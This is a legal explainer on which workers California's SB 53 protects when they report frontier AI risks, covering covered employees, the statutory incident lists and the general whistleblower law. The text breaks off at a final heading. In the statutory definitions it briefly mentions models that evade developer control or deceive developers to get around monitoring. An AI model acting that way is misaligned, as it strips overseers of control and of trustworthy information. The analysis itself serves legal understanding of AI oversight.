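# Which workers California's SB 53 protects when they report frontier AI risks

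## The law, the companies it binds and the reports it concerns

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies that build such models must publish information about them and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish certain workers who report that their employer's work is dangerous.

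What a worker can safely report depends on which of three groups the worker belongs to. *Covered employees* are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are four kinds of grave event, such as a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They can safely report a broken law, or a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. Other employees are protected when they report a broken law, under a general statute that predates SB 53 (section 1102.5 of the Labor Code), but neither statute protects them for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. Neither statute protects people who work for a developer without being its employees, such as contractors and the outside firms that test models.

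Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In September 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the same law.

### What a whistleblower law changes

Most jobs in California have no fixed term, and section 2922 of the Labor Code allows either side to end such a job at will. An employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none, without explanation, unless the law forbids the reason, as it does with race or religion. A whistleblower law also forbids *retaliation*, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report that the law protects. The worker can still be dismissed for other reasons. For example, a researcher who warned the Attorney General in March can lose her job in a June layoff if the company would have let her go anyway.

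Companies seldom record that they fired someone for talking to the government, so it matters who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A worker who wins can get damages, a court order against the company and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. The worker's lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company than the state's penalty. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, while the maximum for breaches of SB 53's other rules is $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with revenue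 in the hundreds of millions.

A frontier developer also may not adopt or enforce "a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, according to the statutory text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. A confidentiality agreement is therefore no defence. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not expressly protect going public even when the danger is imminent.

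### Reports of violations and reports of dangers

A *report of a violation* is a disclosure that the employer has broken a law. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety document. If that document says the company will test whether its model can help with biological weapons before every release, and the company releases a model without running the test, it has broken the law. An engineer who learns of this and tells the Attorney General is reporting a violation. Any employee may make such a report.

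A *report of a danger* is a disclosure that the employer's activities endanger the public, whether or not any law is broken. In a variant of the earlier example, the company did run the test and the results alarmed the tester, but the safety document is loosely written and permits the release. Nobody has lied or missed a deadline. If the tester warns the Attorney General, she is reporting a danger, and SB 53 protects her because assessing such risks is her job. An engineer who has seen the same results and sends the same warning has no such protection unless he can connect what he saw to a breach of some law.

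That "unless" applies to more reports than it did before 2026, because SB 53 created new legal duties. A large developer must publish its *frontier AI framework* (the safety document in the example) and comply with it. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on it. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are also unlawful. Any employee can report a breach of these duties.

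For both kinds of report, the worker needs "reasonable cause to believe" what he or she discloses, so a mistaken report can still be protected. To report a violation, the worker needs grounds to think that the company has broken a rule, which is usually written down somewhere. Reporting a danger is much harder to justify, because the worker needs grounds to think that the danger is "specific and substantial" and that it results from a catastrophic risk.

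### Which companies the law binds

SB 53 binds *frontier developers*, meaning any person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power. Later work on a model also counts toward the total, including fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a company can pass the threshold long after its first training run has ended.

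A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The bill's drafters first set the figure at $100 million and raised it in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators in the last weeks before the law passed.

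The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, regardless of size. Only large developers must have a frontier AI framework, so an employee of a smaller one has fewer violations to report. Large developers are also the only ones required to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. These developers must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and give their officers and directors quarterly summaries.

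The companies SB 53 covers are harder to name than to define, because the law does not create a register of them. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count was probably too low even then, because it relied on public knowledge of training runs, and the law also covers companies that have passed 10^26 operations without disclosing it. The count has also become less reliable since. The Assembly committee's analysis cited a projection that some 2026 models would use about 100 times the computing power used in 2023, and the revenue test is applied again each January to the previous year's revenue.

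No later count appears to have replaced it. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California makes at the start. So an employee of a developer other than OpenAI or xAI can't simply look up whether SB 53 protects her, and may have to work it out from what she knows of the company's training runs.

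The legal definitions may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update them, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but the drafters removed that power.

The whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, and the Institute for Law & AI reads them as covering only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A safety researcher in a San Francisco company's London office may well have to rely on British law instead.

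### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of *catastrophic risk* decides which dangers a covered employee may report when the company has broken no law. It is narrow, and its parts all have to be present together. Section 1107 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reprints, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, will contribute materially to one of two harms: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

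- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, these behaviours were chosen because each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. A search engine might lead someone to the names of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide that person through making one. The committee was following the advice of a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group urged lawmakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible.

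SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These two exclusions limit the definition to dangers that the model itself adds to. The third excludes lawful activity of the federal government, however dangerous, so a covered employee worried about a lawful military use of her company's model cannot rely on this part of SB 53.

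(The September 2025 bill also had a line under which a fall in the value of shares would not count as damage to property. Section 1107 contains no such line. It would matter only to a worker whose warning rested on the $1 billion figure and on investors' losses, which is not a likely case.)

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves some large gaps. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital network and direct it at each step, the attack has "meaningful human oversight", and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that a risk of this kind falls outside the law at any scale. The definition also requires a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels, a few at a time over a year, might never present a catastrophic risk under the statute.

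The casualty threshold also makes it hard for workers to know what they can report. A worker who expects 40 deaths has no catastrophic risk to report, and one who expects some deaths but can't tell whether there would be 10 or 10,000 has to decide whether that amounts to reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this difficulty will keep people quiet, and contrasts SB 53 with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. The worry seems well founded. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk, not a forecast, but an employee deciding whether to stake her career on a report will want to know whether the risk qualifies, and with novel risks she often can't.

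### The state of the law in December 2026

The provisions on workers are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, and California does not appear to have amended them. Counsel Stack's June 2026 copy of section 1107.1 lists only the 2025 act that created it. At the end of the 2026 session, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him. The subjects listed in National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) range from chatbots to workplace surveillance and do not include whistleblowing at frontier developers, though a survey of major bills could miss a small amendment. An ordinary California bill signed in September takes effect the following January, so only an urgency measure could have changed the text before the end of 2026. On 18 November the state also published recommendations for further AI safety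 legislation, which Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes as extending to continuing oversight of developers. These proposals do not yet change anyone's rights.

No federal measure has displaced SB 53, though several target state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November. Colorado rewrote its AI law after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, before any court had ruled.

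The proposal to watch is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblowing is not on that list. But SB 53's transparency and reporting duties are what give an ordinary employee most of the new violations to report, so a federal law that removed those duties could leave the right to report standing with far less to use it on. (Whether "new" would reach duties already in force is unclear.)

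Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed changes that would let state laws stand where they give more protection than the federal law. She outlined them on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a panel in Washington that day, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

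## What makes someone a covered employee

Section 1107(b) of the Labor Code defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 does not define "responsible" or any of the three verbs, so a court would have to start from their ordinary meaning and the wording around them.

"Employee" leaves out contractors and outside evaluators. The employee's job has to involve only one of assessing, managing, or addressing risk, because the verbs are joined by "or". *Assessing* a risk means finding out how likely an incident is or how bad it would be. *Managing* it means deciding what the company does about it, for example by setting the test result that blocks a release. *Addressing* is the broadest of the three. An engineer who writes the filter that stops a model from answering questions about nerve agents addresses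 a risk, even if other people measured the risk and decided on the filter. The words "risk of" cover incidents that might happen, so a tester qualifies even if her company has never had one.

The definition does not include the word "primarily", set a minimum share of working hours, or mention rank. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the law excludes "thousands of low- and mid-level staff". That is true of staff whose jobs have nothing to do with the incidents, but a junior tester qualifies as readily as her director. Section 1107.1(a) supports this reading because it protects reports to "another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue". That condition would be unnecessary if every covered employee had such authority.

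A covered employee's duty has to concern critical safety incidents, some of which fall far short of a catastrophe, so "people who work on catastrophic risk" is too narrow a summary of the definition.

### The four critical safety incidents

Section 1107(c), in the official text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
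- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a foundation model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a foundation model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the second and fourth of these refer to catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds for casualties and damage. A loss of control counts if it injures one person, and weight theft counts if it injures one person or causes any property loss. So an engineer who designs the emergency stop for laboratory equipment run by a model is a covered employee, even if the worst accident she can imagine would hurt two technicians.

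SB 53 has a second list of critical safety incidents, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which determines what a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services. This list is similar to the one in the Labor Code but narrower in two ways. It covers only models above SB 53's computing threshold, while the Labor Code list covers any foundation model. It also counts weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury; the Labor Code list also counts theft that causes property loss.

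Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to defraud people of $2 million, but nobody is hurt. This is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, so the security staff responsible for preventing it are covered employees, even though the developer does not have to report a critical safety incident to the state.

The difference may be an accident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the September changes to the bill, which included dropping models below the computing threshold and limiting some incidents to those that cause harm. Its analysis gives only the narrower list. But in one place the analysis explains catastrophic risk using "foundation model", which looks like wording from an earlier draft, and the Labor Code list may also be left over from an earlier draft.

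A company would have a hard time persuading a court that "critical safety incident" means the same thing in section 1107 as in the Business and Professions Code. Section 1107 takes its definitions of "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" from that code. The drafters could have done the same for "critical safety incident" but wrote a separate list. California courts generally presume that different words in one act carry different meanings, and section 1858 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids judges to add what the Legislature left out or to drop what it put in. The difference is also sensible, because the state may not want its emergency office to hear about every costly theft but may still want the people guarding the weights to be free to speak.

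It is less clear whether the theft of weights is itself a loss of property. The words "results in" suggest some further loss, and a thief who copies weights leaves the originals behind. A fall in the company's share price does not count, under an exclusion that appears in section 1107.2 but not in section 1107. This question hardly matters for security staff, because they need only be responsible for the *risk* of such an incident, and thieves who have a powerful model can plainly cause somebody a loss.

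### Whose job counts and what a worker may report

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees "only if safety issues they surface have already led to injury or death", or if they predict a catastrophe. Its table comparing whistleblower laws lists reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected" under SB 53.

The list of critical safety incidents in section 1107(c) determines whose job counts, but it doesn't limit what a covered employee may report. Section 1107.1, which governs reports, doesn't use the term "critical safety incident". It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Neither has to have harmed anyone, so a tester who learns that her company skipped a promised safety test can tell the Attorney General right away. When the Public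 Press asked state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, whether the law protects reports made before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," which is consistent with the text.

The Public Press is more accurate about dangers too small to count as catastrophic. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports one only if the company has also broken a law. Harm also matters when the violation is a developer's failure to report an incident to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident on the state's list involve harm that has already happened, and the fourth is deception by a model. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, an employee who reports such a failure will therefore usually do so after someone is hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably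 prove" the scale of the damage, but the legal test, reasonable cause to believe, is easier to meet.

Because of the split between the two provisions, SB 53 does not always protect a covered employee who reports a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its operators' control and injures one technician, and the company reports this to the state on time. A safety researcher who then calls the Attorney General about the accident is not disclosing a violation, and one injury may not indicate a danger to more than 50 people. To be protected, she would have to explain why the accident points to a much larger danger. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 because a worker who warns that a critical safety incident is likely has no protection on that ground alone.

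Others have made similar mistakes. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) writes as if an incident must happen before a worker can speak up, and she omits deception, the only incident that requires no harm. A tester who relied on her article might wait for an injury that the law does not require. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, includes the thresholds for catastrophic risk in its list of incidents, so a security engineer who relied on that list could conclude that she is not a covered employee.

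### Three readings of the definition

According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is unclear how broadly "covered employee" applies, and courts may end up deciding. The term could cover anywhere from a handful of specialists to most of the company.

On the narrowest reading, only members of a team assigned to catastrophic risk qualify. SB 53 titles this chapter of the Labor Code "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", and catastrophic dangers are the only dangers a covered employee may report, so protecting only the people who study them would make some sense. The Institute sees one advantage in a limited class because these workers are the best placed to judge the risk, so their reports will be better informed.

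But the drafters had words that would have limited the definition to catastrophic-risk teams, and they did not use them. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Section 1107(b) uses nearly the same verbs, but with "critical safety incidents" instead of "catastrophic risks". A judge who limited the definition to catastrophic-risk teams would be adding a restriction, which section 1858 forbids, and would leave the engineer with the emergency stop unprotected even though her work fits the definition word for word.

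A wider reading covers anyone with safety duties, whatever their team, including alignment researchers, people who build safeguards into models, staff who respond to incidents and employees who write the company's safety framework. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. Section 5(b) of SB 53 supports this reading because it requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature's findings describe whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency. California courts also interpret worker protection laws broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protected a bar employee who complained of unpaid wages, even if the employer she complained to already knew about them.

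But "safety" alone is a poor test of who is covered. AI companies also use the word for work that stops chatbots from insulting users or giving bad medical advice, which has little to do with any of the four incidents. A moderator on a "trust and safety" team is not a covered employee just because of her job title. The test is also too narrow. A security engineer who guards model weights may never have worked on AI safety, but her job is to prevent the first incident on the list.

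The broadest reading includes everyone whose work involves security or safeguards. The Institute sets out the argument that theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it causes property loss, and that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk of such theft. On this reading, covered employees could make up a substantial share of all staff.

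A slightly broader reading would make everyone a covered employee, since nearly every engineer at a frontier developer has to lock her laptop and report suspicious emails. Section 1107.1(j)(1) preserves the rights of "employees who are not covered employees", so the Legislature evidently expected some employees not to be covered, and courts avoid readings that leave a statute's words without effect. They also read the words in a list in light of their neighbors. Beside "assessing" and "managing", "addressing" suggests work aimed at a risk rather than ordinary care taken during other work. A court that consulted the bill's history would also find that the drafters deliberately narrowed the class in September 2025.

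The text best fits a test between the two wider readings, under which an employee qualifies if part of her own job is to measure, prevent or contain one of the four incidents. This test covers a security engineer who guards the weights but not an engineer who merely follows the security rules. The instruction to read SB 53 liberally can decide a close case, such as that of a researcher whose work is several steps removed from any released model, but a court can't use it to ignore the words "responsible for". A court might still choose a narrower test. Luskin expects companies to argue for narrow readings of the law's qualifications, and writes that parties in whistleblower cases often litigate such qualifications.

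### Assigned duties and actual work

"Responsible" can mean that the company has formally assigned someone a duty, or that she does the work. For example, a manager might ask an engineer hired to speed up training runs to spend her Fridays checking whether new models try to evade monitoring, while her job description stays the same. If "responsible" requires a formal assignment, she would not be a covered employee.

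A formal test based on job descriptions would let a company shrink the protected class by editing those descriptions. Employers still have a reasonable argument for the test, because they must notify covered employees of their rights and so need to know who those employees are.

California's overtime rules also depend on what kind of job someone holds. In *Ramirez v. Yosemite Water* (1999), a case about a man who delivered and sold bottled water, the state Supreme Court looked first at how he actually spent his time, and also at whether he was working as his employer could realistically expect. That approach would suit SB 53 well, though no court is bound to use it. It would protect the engineer with the Friday assignment, but probably not a colleague who runs safety tests at weekends on her own initiative, since nobody expects this of her.

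The duty to notify may produce some of the best evidence of which employees a developer considers covered. Under the text reprinted by FindLaw, a developer can comply in two ways. It can post a notice in the workplace and ensure that new and remote covered employees receive an equivalent, or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and have each one acknowledge receipt. A posted notice reaches everyone in the building, so the company can mostly avoid saying who qualifies, but to send the yearly letter it needs a list of names. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises general counsel to identify their companies' covered employees and send them notices.

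A worker who has signed for such a notice can use it in court as evidence that her employer thought she qualified. Not having received one is much weaker evidence that she doesn't qualify, because nothing in SB 53 makes the company's list binding. Still, an engineer who didn't receive the notice when her teammates did could be misled into assuming that she has no protection.

SB 53 does not specify whether a worker must be a covered employee when she discovers a danger or when she reports it. Suppose a tester discovers a danger in February, moves to a product team in March, and reports the danger in April. She was a covered employee when she discovered it, but by April she is no longer responsible for any of the risks on the list. If the company moved her because she had already raised the danger with her manager, the transfer may itself be retaliation, and she was a covered employee when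 she raised it.

### Six roles

The table compares six jobs under the three readings. An alignment researcher studies how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. A dangerous-capability tester checks whether a model can help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, and a pretraining engineer builds the first and largest stage of a model's training. The last column is based on whether part of the job is to measure, prevent or contain one of the four incidents.

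| Role | Catastrophic-risk team only | Anyone with safety duties | Anyone whose work touches security or safeguards | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Only if on that team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tester | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information-security engineer | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she protects model weights |
| Pretraining engineer | No | No | Probably, since she handles the weights | No, unless she also maintains a safeguard |
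| Product manager | No | Only with a specific safety duty | Often | No, unless she helps judge whether safeguards are adequate |
| In-house lawyer | No | Only if she works on the safety framework or incident response | Often | Yes for that work, otherwise no |

Only the tester qualifies on every reading of the definition. The alignment researcher is nearly as certain to qualify, because her field focuses most on deception and loss of control.

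Whether an information-security engineer is covered depends on what she secures. Large developers must describe in their frontier AI frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft, so such a company will find it hard to deny that someone has this duty. An engineer who secures the payroll system has a weaker claim, unless an intruder could reach the weights from there. Covered status may also help the engineer guarding the weights less than it first appears. If she finds them badly protected, she has a danger to report only if a theft could lead to one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. She may do better to show that the company is not following its published framework, which any employee can report.

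It is hard to tell whether a pretraining engineer is covered, and this case matters most to critics of the law. She may be the first person to see that a model has acquired an alarming ability, but noticing a risk does not make her responsible for it. She could be covered if she also filters texts about weapons out of the training data, because that work addresses the risk that the model will help someone build a weapon.

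Most product managers are not covered employees, but a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A product manager who takes part in that review, rather than just learning the outcome, is helping to assess or manage the risk.

A company lawyer who writes the safety framework or the incident response procedure has a good claim to be managing risk, unlike one who negotiates office leases. Even if she is covered, California's professional rules generally forbid her to reveal a client's confidences, with a narrow exception for preventing a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and SB 53 does not address this conflict. Reporting to a superior inside the company is therefore far less risky for her than going to the Attorney General.

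### Employees who work outside California

SB 53 does not specify where a covered employee must live or work. The Institute for Law & AI's test is whether California law governs the employment contract, but California courts have tended to ask where the work happens. They presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the Legislature clearly intended it to. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), a case about pay statements, the state Supreme Court asked whether employees did most of their work in California or, if they did not work mainly in any one state, were based there.

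These tests can lead to different results. A researcher who lives in Nevada and commutes to a California office is probably covered under both. One who works from home in Seattle, under a contract that chooses California law, has a decent argument under the Institute's test and a weaker one under the approach in *Ward*. She could argue that the retaliation took place in California because executives in San Francisco decided to fire her. She could also cite the duty to notify covered employees who work remotely, but this is weak support because remote workers may live in California.

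The provision on injunctions (court orders that could, for instance, stop a dismissal) helps her slightly more. A covered employee may seek one in any county where the violation occurred, or where "the person resides or transacts business". It is unclear whether "the person" is the worker or the company. Luskin takes the provision to cover both the worker's home and the employer's place of business. If so, the Seattle researcher could file in the developer's home county. But a rule about which court hears a case doesn't settle whether she has the right to seek an injunction.

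According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York's general whistleblower law protects AI company employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This protection is not limited to safety staff, so a pretraining engineer in a California developer's New York office may have more protection than a covered employee at headquarters.

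### Rulings and guidance in 2026

As of December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted "covered employee" in a published decision, though a trial court's order could easily go unnoticed. The state does not appear to have issued guidance on the term either. A client alert in the National Law Review in February repeated the definition without interpreting it. Companies' notices might show which workers they consider covered, but these are usually internal, and none seems to have become public.

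One lawsuit could lead to a ruling on who counts as a covered employee. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued in California state court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). xAI is a frontier developer, but the case will test the definition only if he relies on SB 53 and was fired after the law took effect. He would then have to show that his job included responsibility for one of the four incidents. His complaints about bias would not help him under SB 53 unless they disclosed a breach of its transparency rules.

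The Attorney General's office may have to decide sooner who qualifies, because from 1 January 2027 it must publish a yearly anonymized and aggregated report on the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions is unlikely to help, because "covered employee" is not among the terms it must consider.

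## What protects engineers outside safety roles

Most engineers at a frontier developer build and run models, and their jobs do not concern the four critical safety incidents. They are probably not covered employees, and critics of SB 53 argue that this leaves them exposed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments that narrowed eligibility. By contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, argued in a letter reprinted by the Assembly committee that existing law already covered whistleblowing about AI safety.

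An engineer outside a safety role has strong protection when she reports a violation of the law, in some ways stronger than what SB 53 gives covered employees. If she warns of a danger that breaks no law, she has almost no protection, even if she tells only her manager.

### How section 1102.5 works

Section 1102.5 protects any employee, in any industry, who has reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. SB 53 also uses the "reasonable cause to believe" standard. A company's internal policy is not a statute or regulation, so section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports only a breach of that policy.

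Under section 1102.5, an engineer outside a safety role may report a violation of law to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. She may also testify to a public body that is investigating. For covered employees, SB 53's own list of recipients outside the company includes only the Attorney General and federal authorities. It omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that any employee can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5.

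The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline. The office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the Assembly committee's summary of section 1102.7. (The Institute writes that reports to the Attorney General carry no confidentiality requirement, which seems to overlook the hotline.)

Since 2014, section 1102.5 has expressly applied whether or not reporting is part of the worker's job. This rules out an old employer argument that a worker paid to flag problems is only doing her job when she flags one, and so is not a whistleblower. SB 53's protection for covered employees lacks this wording, although covered employees are by definition people whose job is to deal with risks. A company could try the old argument on a tester who sent alarming results to her boss. It ought to fail, because it would remove protection from the people the provision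 covers.

The section was once much narrower. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to California employment law, describes how amendments and court decisions extended it to reports made to the employer, to wrongdoing by co-workers or third parties, and to employees who were not the first to report. The last change matters at AI companies because a dozen engineers may notice the same skipped test. In *Kolla's*, the case of the bar employee with unpaid wages, the trial court rejected the retaliation claim because she had complained to her employer and not to an agency. The Court of Appeal found that the trial court had used an outdated version of the law, according to Justia's summary.

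Section 1102.5 goes further than SB 53 in three respects. The text that FindLaw reprints forbids employers to punish someone because they believe she "disclosed or may disclose" a violation, while SB 53 mentions only retaliation "for disclosing". Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. And it protects an employee whose relative reported a violation, if both work for the same employer. The Institute criticizes SB 53 for leaving relatives out, which matters in the Bay Area because, as it points out, spouses there often both work in AI.

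Retaliation may also be easier to prove under section 1102.5. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including conduct protected by chapter 5, which contains section 1102.5. SB 53 puts its whistleblower provisions in a new chapter, 5.1, so a covered employee who reports only a danger may not get the presumption that an ordinary engineer reporting a violation would.

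The two routes to court are otherwise similar, and the company bears the same burden of proof in both. The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 goes to the employee, not the state.

For an engineer at an AI company, the main weakness of section 1102.5 is its exception for trade secrets. The section does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception. An AI company can claim that much of what a pretraining engineer knows is a trade secret, including the composition of the training data and the model's test results. A court would probably not let the company defeat every report this way, but the engineer has good reason to describe the violation without handing over code or data.

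Federal law gives engineers outside safety roles limited protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from trade secret claims to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity should defeat a lawsuit over the disclosure, but it does not prohibit the company from firing the engineer.

### What SB 53 gave every employee to report

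Section 1107.1(j)(1) preserves other employees' rights under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. This rules out the argument that SB 53 displaced the general law because it deals specifically with frontier developers.

That provision covers SB 53's whistleblower rules as well as its transparency rules. If a company punishes a tester for warning the Attorney General, an engineer outside a safety role can report the punishment as a violation, even though SB 53 gives that engineer no right to repeat the warning.

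Before 2026, an engineer who saw her company ignore its own safety policy often had nothing to report. Newsom's working group gave this as its example of conduct that may endanger people without breaking any law: releasing a model without following the company's safety protocol. SB 53 made that unlawful for large developers. Its duties to publish a report on each new model, report incidents and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk apply to developers of every size. A large developer must also:

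- publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- summarize in its report on each new model the catastrophic risk assessments it made, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework.

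The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is probably the most useful of these to an engineer outside safety, because it can let her report a danger as a violation. Suppose a company tells the public that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and the engineer has seen the model give such help. She can report the statement, and she will have to describe the danger to explain why the statement is false. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so her report is stronger if she can show that the people responsible for the statement had seen the same results. The Institute describes the ban as applying to large developers, but the California Legislature's official text applies the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk to every frontier developer.

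Engineers outside safety roles have a harder time basing a protected disclosure on an unreported incident. The company has 15 days to report an incident, so an engineer who calls the state on the fifth day may have no violation to disclose, unless the incident posed an imminent risk and the 24-hour deadline for such incidents has passed. She will also struggle to learn whether the company reported it, since California's public records law does not give access to these reports. The Institute suggests that companies now have a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody mistakenly reports a violation to the Attorney General.

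SB 53 requires a large developer to follow whatever safety framework it publishes, but an engineer who relied on the press could conclude that her company's safety policy has no legal force. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, voluntary rather than legally required. Five months earlier, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, had described the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California, which is closer to the law. The engineer does need to check that she has the right document, because a company may also keep a separate voluntary policy, and breaking that policy would be a violation only if the company had misled people about it.

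### The danger that breaks no law

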